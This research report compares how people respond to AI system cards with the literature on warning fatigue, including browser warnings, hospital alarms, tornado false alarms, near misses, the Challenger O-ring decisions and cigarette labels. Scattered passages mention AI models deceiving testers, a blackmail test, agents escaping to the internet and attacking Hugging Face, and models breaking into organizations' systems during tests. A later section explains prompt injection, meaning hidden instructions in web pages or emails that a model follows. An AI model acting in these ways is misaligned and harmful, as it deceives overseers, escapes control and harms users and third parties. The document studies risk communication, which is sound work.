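A warning can also slow people down without measurably changing what they decide. In *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 42 students to approve or refuse payments on a simulated phone screen. A fraud warning slowed their decisions from about 1.7 to 2.4 seconds but made no significant difference to how many payments they refused. To find out whether habituation does harm, researchers therefore have to measure what people do.

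### A three-week experiment with phone apps

In a second experiment, Vance and colleagues asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. The students used their own Android phones and an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but about a third of the warnings included a worrying one, such as permission to delete the user's photos or charge purchases to their credit card.

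The students had instructions to reject any app with one of four risky permissions, and they had to pass a quiz on which four they were. The warning always looked the same for 55 of the students, while its appearance kept changing for the other 47. The average student saw fewer than five warnings a day.

| Warning | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
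| Always the same appearance | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

The decline came in very small steps. Vance and colleagues fitted a model in which each warning multiplies the odds of obeying the next one by a constant. (The odds are the chance of obeying divided by the chance of not obeying.) For the unchanging warning, the constant was about 0.973, so each exposure reduced the odds by less than 3%. The odds at the start were 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. After 71 warnings, the average number that a student saw, they would be

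6.7 × 0.973⁷¹ ≈ 1.0

which means a 50% chance of obeying, close to the 55% that the researchers observed. For the changing warning, the constant was about 0.988, and the same calculation gives 74%. Nobody would notice a 3% loss from one warning to the next, yet within three weeks it had removed about a third of the protection.

After a day or more without warnings, students' odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high as they would have been without the break. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1, which would mean no recovery, to 5.

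Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to demonstrating harmful desensitization, because the hit rate fell for warnings that the students knew were serious. When the researchers asked at the end how much each permission concerned them, the students could still tell the risky ones from the safe ones, rating them an average of 6 and 2 out of 7, respectively. However, the researchers didn't report how often the students rejected safe apps, so readers can't calculate d′ from the published results.

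The students may also have stopped believing the warnings. Nothing bad happened to those who installed a risky app, so the cry-wolf effect could explain some of the decline. Rejecting an app also took more time, because they had to find another one to review.

But both groups had the same experience of harmless apps, and only the appearance of the warning differed, so the cry-wolf effect can't easily explain why one group ended 21 points above the other. It could explain much of the 11-point fall that remained when the appearance kept changing.

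### Millions of browser warnings

A web browser shows a full-page warning when it suspects that a site is dangerous. Security experts long assumed that most people click through these warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested that assumption with records of more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing.

The table shows what share of malware, phishing and SSL warnings users ignored. Malware warnings appear for sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings appear for sites that trick people into giving away passwords. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't verify that it has a secure connection to the right site.

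| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users obeyed most of the warnings in five of the six categories. Earlier laboratory studies had found much lower compliance, partly because they tested older warnings and partly because participants felt safe in a laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

The figures also track how accurate the warnings were. Google's list of malware and phishing sites contained very few mistakes, whereas a careless website owner could easily set off an SSL warning. According to earlier research that Akhawe and Felt cite, a fifth of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered a false one. People who had learned which warnings to trust would behave roughly like this, although the three kinds of warning also differ in wording and in the harm they describe.

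Chrome's SSL warning was the exception. Users ignored it more often than Firefox's, but much of the gap has explanations other than numbness. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. If someone heeds the warning on one site but visits another nine times despite it, Firefox would record one warning ignored out of two, or 50%, and Chrome would record nine out of ten, or 90%. Chrome also blocked some important sites completely when their certificates failed, so its figures left out cases in which users might have been more careful.

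Design explains part of the rest. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, showed randomly chosen Chrome users a copy of the Firefox warning. They ignored it 56.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's own. Felt and colleagues estimate that design accounts for between a third and a half of the original gap. They suspect that the text, the layout or the choice of default button made the difference, since several more obvious changes had almost no effect:

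- adding a picture of a policeman;
- restyling the page in Google's colours;
- requiring a second click, which 98% of the people who had made the first click went on to make.

A new look is evidently not enough to make a warning effective. In the app experiment, the warning's appearance had to keep changing to slow the decline. Felt and colleagues found no decline in ten days of data, even among people who saw the warning repeatedly, but that period may have been too short to reveal one.

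A warning's prominence can affect people's responses more than its content does. Ebert, Ackermann and Bearth (2022), in *When information security depends on font size*, showed 1,486 people a website's request to track them, with a warning about either a severe or a mild consequence. Making the warning text larger increased the share who refused by about 65%. Depending on the text size, people could respond very differently to the same threat, or similarly to threats of very different severity. A fall in response to a serious warning might therefore be due only to smaller text.

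Akhawe and Felt did find one pattern that looks like fatigue. The most common SSL error, a certificate from an issuer that the browser didn't recognize, made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and users ignored it 81.8% of the time. They ignored the much rarer warnings about expired certificates 57.4% of the time. About half of those who clicked through the common error did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate.

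That could be habituation or recalibration. Some sites always produce the common error, so a regular visitor learns to expect it, while a certificate that has just expired comes as a surprise. The researchers couldn't separate the two explanations because their privacy rules prevented them from finding out which warnings were false. Weinberger and Felt argue in *A Week to Remember* that a browser shouldn't keep repeating a warning the user believes is false, because doing so makes the browser less trustworthy without making anyone safer.

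Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked over 6,000 people why they had just obeyed or ignored a real warning. The reasons varied with the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. This is good evidence that people often have reasons for ignoring a warning, but weaker evidence against habituation, because people can't report a process they aren't aware of.

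### False alarms in intensive care

Intensive care monitors track each patient's heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure, and sound an alarm when a reading looks dangerous. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm for 461 adult patients. The total was 2,558,760, according to Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2015), in *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements*. Specially trained nurses checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the patients' recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false.

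Accuracy varied greatly with the type of alarm. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, an article by a colleague of Drew, gives the range. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes if untreated, were right 68.7% of the time, while alarms for ventricular bradycardia, a slow heart rhythm, were right 3.3% of the time. A nurse who runs to a fibrillation alarm but finishes a task before checking a bradycardia alarm is responding sensibly to that difference.

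Even a true alarm may not need a response. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* describes an earlier study that recorded 2,942 alarms in 298 hours. Of these, 86% were false, 6% were true but clinically irrelevant, and 8% mattered to the patient's care. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes a children's unit where staff recorded 2,176 alarms in a week. Of those, 119 led to a change in treatment, and another 576 went off because staff were handling the patient or the equipment.

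These counts give the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that need action. For the 298-hour study, it is

235 / 2,942 ≈ 8%

Even a very good monitor can have a low PPV when emergencies are rare. Suppose a patient has a real emergency during one of every thousand checks on average, and the monitor detects 99% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other checks. It will produce 0.99 true alarms and 9.99 false ones per thousand checks, which is a PPV of about 9%.

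### Too many alerts or too few that matter

A hospital can reduce the number of alarms without making them more informative, though people often describe alarm fatigue as a problem of quantity. The 298-hour study can illustrate the first point. The second and third rows of the table are hypothetical.

| | Alarms | Alarms that matter | PPV | Alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 2,942 | 235 | 8% | 9.9 |
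| Half of all alarms removed at random | 1,471 | 118 | 8% | 4.9 |
| 80% of the false alarms removed | 918 | 235 | 26% | 3.1 |

Removing half the alarms at random would speed up staff who are slow because they have too many alarms to answer, but not staff who are slow because they have learned that alarms seldom mean anything. Each remaining alarm would be as likely as before to waste their time, and the unit would lose half of the alarms that mattered. Removing false alarms instead would reduce the workload and make each remaining alarm more likely to matter.

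The two causes also require different evidence. A nurse who has too many alarms to answer should respond most slowly in the busiest hours, even if every alarm is real. A nurse who has learned to expect false alarms should respond slowly even in a quiet hour, but faster to the types of alarm that are usually real.

*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses sometimes ignore alarms or turn them off inappropriately. Either can be fatal, and the US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have both attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. In 2014 the Joint Commission made safer alarm systems one of its national goals.

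### Response times and repeated reminders

For *Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They timed the nurses' responses to alarms and counted how many alarms needing no action the same patient had produced in the previous two hours. The more of these alarms there had been, the more slowly the nurses responded. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward needed no action.

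The result fits alarm fatigue, but Bonafide and colleagues note that workload could also have slowed the nurses. Because so few alarms needed action, most of the measured responses were to unimportant ones. A nurse who has answered 80 pointless alarms from the same patient has good reason to expect the next to be pointless too. To establish harmful desensitization, the researchers would have to show that responses to real emergencies also slowed.

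Doctors face a similar problem with the electronic reminders in patients' records. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) uses three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians to examine whether they ignored alerts because they were overloaded or because they had become desensitized to them.

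Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same appointment, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, as it should have if clinicians were becoming desensitized to them.

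This differs from the app experiment, where the response declined steadily. One possible reason is that a new patient makes a familiar reminder informative again. A doctor who has seen a hundred flu vaccination prompts still doesn't know whether the next patient needs the vaccine, but learns nothing from a repeated prompt about a patient who refused it last month.

### Cutting and tiering alarms

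Hospitals have tried to solve the problem by removing alarms and sorting them into tiers. At Boston Medical Center, Whalen, Covelle and colleagues changed the heart-rate limits that set off an alarm and raised the remaining heart-rate alarms to a level that required a nurse to check the patient's reading each time (*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, 2014). The number of audible alarms fell by 89%, staff were more satisfied, and the team found no harm to patients from missed events. The main result is a count of alarms, so it doesn't show how much faster nurses responded to the ones that remained.

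In *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) measured how doctors at two hospitals responded to software warnings about dangerous drug combinations. Both hospitals' software used the same database, but one hospital presented the warnings differently according to severity, while the other presented them all the same way.

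| Severity of the warning | Accepted at the hospital with tiers | Accepted at the hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The software at the first hospital blocked the most dangerous combinations, so the 100% doesn't show that doctors chose to follow the warnings. The second row is better evidence that tiers help, since doctors there could override the warning. But 29% is low, and the two hospitals may have differed in other ways, because neither this study nor the one in Boston randomly assigned staff to the old and new systems.

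The 34% figure is more worrying because it means that, without tiers, doctors overrode about two-thirds of the most serious warnings. This suggests that many had stopped distinguishing these warnings from the rest. Some doctors will have had good medical reasons, but it's hard to believe that most did.

### Long documents read a few times a year

The most important difference between system cards and alarms is how often people see them. Students in the app experiment saw almost five warnings a day, whereas even Anthropic publishes a system card only every few weeks. If attention partly recovers overnight, it may recover much more over several weeks, although none of these experiments tested a break that long. People who read every developer's cards have shorter breaks, as do journalists who cover AI incidents every day.

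But a reader may encounter dozens of findings in a single card in one afternoon. Ancker's result for several reminders in one appointment is more relevant here than the result for reminders over several years. It suggests that each additional finding could reduce the response to the others, even for someone who has never read a card before. Publishing cards less often wouldn't prevent such overload.

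The speed of the decision also matters. Nearly half of the Chrome users who ignored an SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds, and automatic processes such as repetition suppression can easily affect a choice that quick. A specialist who spends hours on a card has time to notice an unfamiliar result under a familiar heading. The browser studies are a better guide to people who see only a headline and decide in a second or two whether to open the article.

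*Identical form* carries over most directly, because developers reuse headings, tables and whole sentences from one card to the next. Vance and colleagues summarize an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its content changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. Readers could similarly miss a one-word change in a card's risk rating.

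Changing the appearance of each system card might help people notice such things, but it would also make the cards harder to compare. Readers need to compare cards, for example to follow the figures on test recognition, whereas a browser user has no reason to compare today's warning with last month's. A developer could keep the format of the tables the same and highlight what had changed since the previous card.

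The last difference is whether the reader can act. A nurse can go to the bedside and a browser user can close the page, so researchers can count a failure to do so as a missed response. Most people who read that a model deceived its testers have nothing comparable to do, so their inaction would look the same whether they were alarmed, bored or unconvinced. The comparison works better for a company deciding whether to let a model delete files without approval, or for an official with the power to open an inquiry.

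## Tornado false alarms and NASA near misses

Tornado warnings are a good test of the cry-wolf effect on the public because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States turn out to be false alarms. Their frequency is also closer to that of system cards than the frequency of hospital alarms is. An average county in the southeastern United States gets two or three tornado warnings a year, while a nurse in intensive care may hear ten alarms an hour.

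Some researchers find that people respond less to tornado warnings where false alarms are common, and others find no difference. Studies of near misses are more consistent. People tend to treat a near miss as a success and take more risks afterwards, unless someone shows them how close they came to harm. The near-miss research matters more for AI, because a model that escapes during a test and does no damage is a near miss, not a false alarm.

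### False alarms and tornado casualties

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that are false in this sense, so a ratio of 75% means a positive predictive value of 25%. (It is not the false-alarm rate F, which describes how often a reader responds to minor reports.)

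*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used data on tornadoes from 1986 onward to compare parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios, meaning the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado. It found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher ratios, even after controlling for tornado strength, tornado frequency and the length of advance warning.

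Casualties matter most, but they are indirect evidence about behaviour. Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. Storms that are hard to forecast might also be hard to see coming, which would raise both the false-alarm ratio and the death toll.

Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing warnings, but their skill has not improved, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. In signal detection terms, d′ (their ability to tell tornadoes from other storms) stayed the same, so the higher threshold led to fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes. This change saves lives only if people take the remaining warnings more seriously.

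### Two surveys that disagree

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people directly what they had done. They telephoned 804 people in the areas of 17 recent tornadoes or tornado warnings, within about a month of each event. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. For a county whose ratio was ten percentage points higher, their model multiplies the odds of acting by

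e^(−0.020 × 10) ≈ 0.82

which is a fall of 18%. The odds of taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, fell by about 39%. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, partly because only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults online in 12 southeastern states and found that the local false alarm ratio didn't predict whether people had acted. This differs from the earlier finding that the odds of acting fell 18% for each ten-point rise in the ratio. A shortage of data doesn't explain the difference, because the margins of error in the two pairs of surveys allow for a fall of at most about 6%.

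However, the two teams measured different things. Trainor's respondents described an event from the past few weeks, whereas Lim's recalled a past tornado, and people's memories of what they did in an emergency are unreliable. Lim's respondents also lived in places where false alarms are especially common. For about 30% of them, every warning in their county over five years had been false. If people stop listening once most warnings are false, comparing places with high and even higher false alarm rates might not reveal the effect.

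Hardly anyone in either survey knew their local false alarm ratio. Nearly two-thirds of Trainor's respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the true ratio was above 50% in most of their areas. Lim's respondents guessed 39% on average, while the true figure for their counties was about 87%, and their guesses had almost no correlation with the true ratios.

The weather service doesn't tell the public when a warning was false, and people disagree about what counts as a false alarm. In Trainor's survey, 41% of respondents described it as a reasonable warning that didn't come true. Another 35% described it as a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them mentioned lies. A few denied that false alarms exist.

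People might still respond to a record they can't describe, as someone can learn to distrust a car without counting its breakdowns. Or the ratio may be a proxy for some other difference between counties. The surveys can't show which explanation is right. One of Lim's findings also goes against the cry-wolf effect, since people who thought false alarms were *more* common were slightly more likely to have taken action. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely are more likely both to notice false alarms and to take shelter.

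The effect is easier to believe when everybody knows an alarm was false. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town in Washington state where an evacuation alarm has repeatedly gone off for no reason. Each time, the mayor drives to the evacuation site and finds that "nobody's coming up". One resident would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, but admits that this is probably the wrong decision.

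AI disclosures are more like tornado warnings in this respect, since no authority announces which were false alarms. Readers have to rely on impressions, which trust may influence. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers believed false alarms were rarer, whatever the actual record. Trust could shape these beliefs or result from them, but the finding suggests that a distrusted AI company could get a reputation for false alarms that its record doesn't justify.

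### An experiment with icy roads

In a laboratory, researchers can control the number of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a road maintenance company. LeClerc (2014) describes the task in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. On each of 60 nights, the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads for $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. Salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%, because 20% of $5,000 is $1,000.

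Most of the students also received advice from a computer, which recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing passed a threshold that differed between groups. Half of those who received advice also saw the probability of freezing.

| Threshold for advising salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed (of 18) | Average expected cost, advice only | Average expected cost, advice and probability |
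|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

The expected cost is $1,000 for a night with salting and $5,000 times the chance of freezing for a night without it, so luck doesn't affect the expected cost. Students who received the most false alarms made the worst decisions. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to their decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice. At a 40% threshold, the advice missed most of the freezing nights, and students followed it less.

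Stating the probability helped more. At the 20% threshold, it lowered the expected cost from $1,050 to $991. Perfect use of the forecasts would have lowered it to $920. Students also followed the advice more often. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study of a similar game, found that probabilities were better than flat recommendations at persuading people to take precautions, because false certainty made the recommendations more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect.

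One likely reason is that a quiet year is only weak evidence against Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI, just as a mild night doesn't contradict a forecast of a 30% chance of frost.

The experiment didn't test an important case, a source that is nearly always right. Even the most sparing advice was wrong more than half the time. LeClerc's earlier experiments suggest that early errors can do lasting damage to trust. When almost 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, students followed the advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it. When inaccurate forecasts came before accurate ones, trust didn't recover.

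### Near misses as successes

A false alarm warns of a danger that never arrives, while in a near miss the danger arrives but something prevents the harm. The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 was neither, since the engineer was fictional. The incident in May 2026, when agents reached the internet from OpenAI's systems two months before they attacked Hugging Face, was much closer to a near miss.

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes a study in which students, NASA employees and NASA contractors read about a project manager and rated him or her. The manager's decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure, depending on the version they read. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. They judged the manager by the outcome, even though luck had played a part in it.

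In further experiments, everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Some extra confidence after a near miss might be rational, because a near miss can be evidence that a system is tougher than people feared. But Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so a pollster who asked only for probabilities could miss the change.

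The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

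In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. Sandman, a risk communication consultant, distinguishes between doing a good job of preventing an accident and being saved by dumb luck. He also says people find near misses reassuring much more often than alarming.

The reassuring interpretation is sometimes correct. If a safeguard stopped the harm and would do so again, the event is evidence that the safeguard works. When Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations during tests, two of the organizations didn't notice, so nobody could credit their defences with the lack of serious damage. Readers can tell these cases apart if a disclosure explains what prevented the harm, but they may feel safe if it reports only that no harm occurred.

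Unlike the cry-wolf effect, this route to harmful desensitization doesn't require disbelief. Readers could believe a dozen accurate reports about contained incidents and conclude from them that containment is reliable.

The number of near misses on record also depends on whether people report them. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes Peter Madsen's finding that NASA catalogued more near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project. People at NASA were reporting few near misses in the period when the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, after foam had struck its wing. This is another reason not to take a low count of AI incident reports as a sign of safety.

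### The decision to launch Challenger

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Shuttle booster rockets were built in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The gas wasn't supposed to damage the rings at all, but it eroded one on the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981.

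Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, took the damage seriously. They tested how much material a ring could lose and still seal the joint, found a margin of safety, and noted that there was a second ring behind the first. Vaughan found that they went through the same steps as the damage recurred:

1. They found a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. They officially acknowledged that the risk might be higher than they had thought.
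3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

Each safe return then became evidence in the next review. Engineers came to expect some erosion and no longer treated familiar damage as an anomaly. When the damage got worse, they found reasons to accept that too. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found soot that had blown past a first ring. On a flight that April, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second. NASA then imposed a formal constraint on launches because of the joint, but waived it for each flight that followed.

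On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature in their experience. NASA managers challenged the evidence because gas had also got past an O-ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers conferred among themselves, overruled the engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

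People followed NASA's procedures and recorded the damage, and Vaughan rejects the explanation that reckless managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. The schedule mattered mostly because it had shaped what everyone regarded as a reasonable decision. Each review seemed reasonable to those taking part, and the organization's layers made it hard for anyone to see how far the standard had moved.

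Her account influenced NASA's later thinking. According to a NASA history volume (2006), the Columbia accident investigators stressed causes beyond the technical failure more than the Challenger investigators had, partly at Vaughan's urging.

Still, Vaughan chose a case that ended in disaster. Literary Hub's *How We Prepare for the Worst Case Scenario or Fail To* draws on her work to argue that near misses only buy time before an inevitable "final disaster", but one case can't support that claim. Other organizations may have been right to accept an anomaly and never been studied because no disaster followed.

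### AI products and the absence of attacks

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to products built on language models. Rehberger was mainly concerned with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison quotes the argument that companies let model output trigger actions with real consequences, even though models don't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies lower their guard or drop human review because "it worked last time", and they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

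The argument identifies a real error in reasoning. A product's clean record is little evidence of how it would withstand an attack if nobody has seriously tried to attack it. But the quoted passages include no data on how much human review companies have dropped, or on whether they replaced it with better safeguards. Some of these products may never have had a stricter standard to drift from, in which case the problem is ordinary carelessness.

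Willison describes deviance as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards. Vaughan's case, the Challenger launch, is more troubling because the protocols were working as designed. Telling a company's staff to follow the rules would prevent the carelessness Rehberger describes, but it might not have prevented the launch.

Willison also wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes economic harm that makes headlines. The reaction to the Hugging Face attack, which had a real victim, makes that worry reasonable.

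People can also relax when they cannot tell whether they are in danger. For *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), Meng, Liu and colleagues interviewed 19 North Korean defectors living without papers in northeast China. The defectors feared surveillance by China and North Korea through their phones, but could not reliably tell whether anyone was watching. Most had barely used a smartphone before leaving North Korea.

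Over time their fear declined in two ways. In what Meng and colleagues call *adaptive habituation*, people became less afraid because they had learned something specific, which let them take more precise precautions. In *erosive habituation*, people dropped precautions only because a long time had passed without visible harm. More of the defectors showed erosive habituation, reasoning that nothing had gone wrong so far. The sample is small, and the researchers interviewed each person only once, relying on participants' memories of how their habits had changed.

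Both kinds are broader than habituation as psychologists define it, since there was no repeated warning to get used to. Adaptive habituation is close to recalibration. Erosive habituation is the mistake that Rehberger attributes to AI companies, and readers of system cards can make it too. For example, a reader who worries less about blackmail after reading how Anthropic changed its training has learned something. The mistake is to worry less just because no chatbot has blackmailed a user yet. Both readers would give a pollster the same answer about how worried they were, so the pollster would have to ask why to tell them apart.

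### Whether publishing a deviation normalizes it

Publishing incidents should make it harder for standards to slip gradually. NASA and its contractor kept their discussion of the O-rings largely internal, and nearly everyone involved was preparing for a launch. People with no stake in a model's release can read its system card, compare it with earlier ones, and object if the standard has dropped.

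But a system card also resembles Vaughan's sequence. The developer finds troubling behaviour, acknowledges it, reviews the evidence, rates the risk as acceptable and releases the model. If no disaster follows, the developer can use that model as a baseline in the next card. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had no new concerning alignment properties compared with Fable 5. This comparison is useful for showing what changed, but using it to justify the concerning properties both models share would repeat the argument NASA's engineers made about erosion they had seen before.

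People can therefore normalize a deviation even after writing it down, and the formal record may make this more likely by turning an open question into a settled one. The developer's reason for accepting the behaviour matters more. A developer has good reason to accept it after adding a safeguard or coming to understand the cause better, but not merely because earlier models did the same and nothing happened.

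It also matters whether a finding can still stop the release. A developer could publicly commit in advance to delaying a model if a test gave a certain result, so that outsiders would notice if it later changed the criterion. NASA's launch constraint was similar, but the people who wanted to fly could waive it, and the public didn't know it existed.

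## Product warning labels, recalls and breach notices

Adults repeatedly receive official warnings about cigarettes, food, cars and stolen data, and they disregard many of them. Repetition partly explains this for cigarettes, since surveys in several countries have found that smokers respond less to the same warnings as the years pass. There is little evidence for the popular explanation that people ignore product recalls and data breach notices because of fatigue. The more likely reasons seem to be that complying is a nuisance or that people think the notice concerns someone else.

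A warning can also protect people who never read it. If a company changes its product to avoid putting a warning on it, every buyer benefits. System cards might work similarly, even though few people read them.

### Wear-out of cigarette warnings

Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day handles the pack about 7,000 times a year. Researchers use the term *warning wear-out* for the decline in a warning's effectiveness over repeated exposures. *Effectiveness of Text-Only Cigarette Health Warnings in Japan* cites evidence of wear-out in Canada, the United States and Mauritius from the International Tobacco Control surveys, in which smokers in many countries answer similar questions.

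*The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a review, summarizes Li and colleagues' 2015 study of smokers in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The impact of warnings declined in all three countries. Two sets of warnings in rotation seemed to lose impact as fast as a single set. Li and colleagues concluded that a warning's size may do more to slow the decline than its type, though both probably contribute.

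The rotation result seems to conflict with the phone-app experiment, in which warnings that kept changing lost much less of their effect. But a smoker who sees a pack 20 times a day has plenty of chances to get used to two sets of warnings.

In another study in the review, pictorial warnings started out more effective than text warnings and remained so throughout, even though they lost more of their effect. A researcher who looked only at the rate of decline could miss this advantage.

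New warnings can restore some of the response. The United Kingdom introduced large new pictorial warnings together with standardized packs, which carry no brand design. *The Response of Smokers to Health Warnings on Packs* reports on surveys before the change, shortly after it and about two years later. After the change, smokers noticed the warnings and thought about them more often. Both responses then declined but stayed above their original levels. The share of smokers who had forgone a cigarette because of the warnings rose from 9.4% to 11.7%, then fell to 10.9%, but the fall was not statistically significant. Norway introduced standardized packs without new warnings, and smokers there paid less attention to the warnings than before.

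What counts as a response also matters. India strengthened the labels on smokeless tobacco in 2016, and *Evaluation of the effectiveness of the Indian government's policies* compares users' answers before and after the change.

| Response to the labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed them often or regularly | 37.2% | 35.8% |
| Thought "a lot" about the risks because of them | 17.9% | 33.6% |
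| Felt "a lot" more likely to quit because of them | 18.9% | 36.6% |
| Avoided looking at them | 10.1% | 40.2% |
| Gave up tobacco at least a couple of times because of them | 36.6% | 35.2% |

Four times as many people looked away from the labels after the change, but people who avoid a label because it upsets them are not desensitized to it. Someone tracking eye movements might mistake this avoidance for falling interest, and someone who measured only how often people noticed the labels would conclude that the change had failed. The last row is less encouraging, since stronger feelings about quitting did not lead more people to give up tobacco, even briefly.

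Part of the wear-out in these surveys may come from changes in who still smokes. If the people most affected by a warning quit, the remaining smokers will respond less on average, even if no one has become used to the warning. Smokers also learn facts from the labels, which they can't learn again from later packs. The review cites a study in which Australian smokers became more likely to know that smoking causes blindness after a warning about it appeared.

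Drovandi, Teague and colleagues (2019), in *Smoker perceptions of health warnings on cigarette packaging and cigarette sticks*, surveyed 678 smokers in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents considered the warnings on packs minimally effective in prompting them to quit, and explained that they had become desensitized to them or that the warnings seemed irrelevant.

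The health concern that warning labels are meant to create can persist after the labels lose their effect. In another study in the review, smokers in the same four countries cited concern for personal health more often than any other reason for thinking about quitting between 2002 and 2015. It was also the reason most strongly associated with a later attempt to quit.

### California's Proposition 65

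Proposition 65, which California adopted in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about significant exposure to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. The list had 879 entries in August 2026, according to *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics*. They range from solvents and pesticides to naturally occurring compounds. The state reviews the list at least once a year but doesn't rank the hazards by the strength of the evidence, as *Identification and Prioritization of Environmental Reproductive Hazards* points out.

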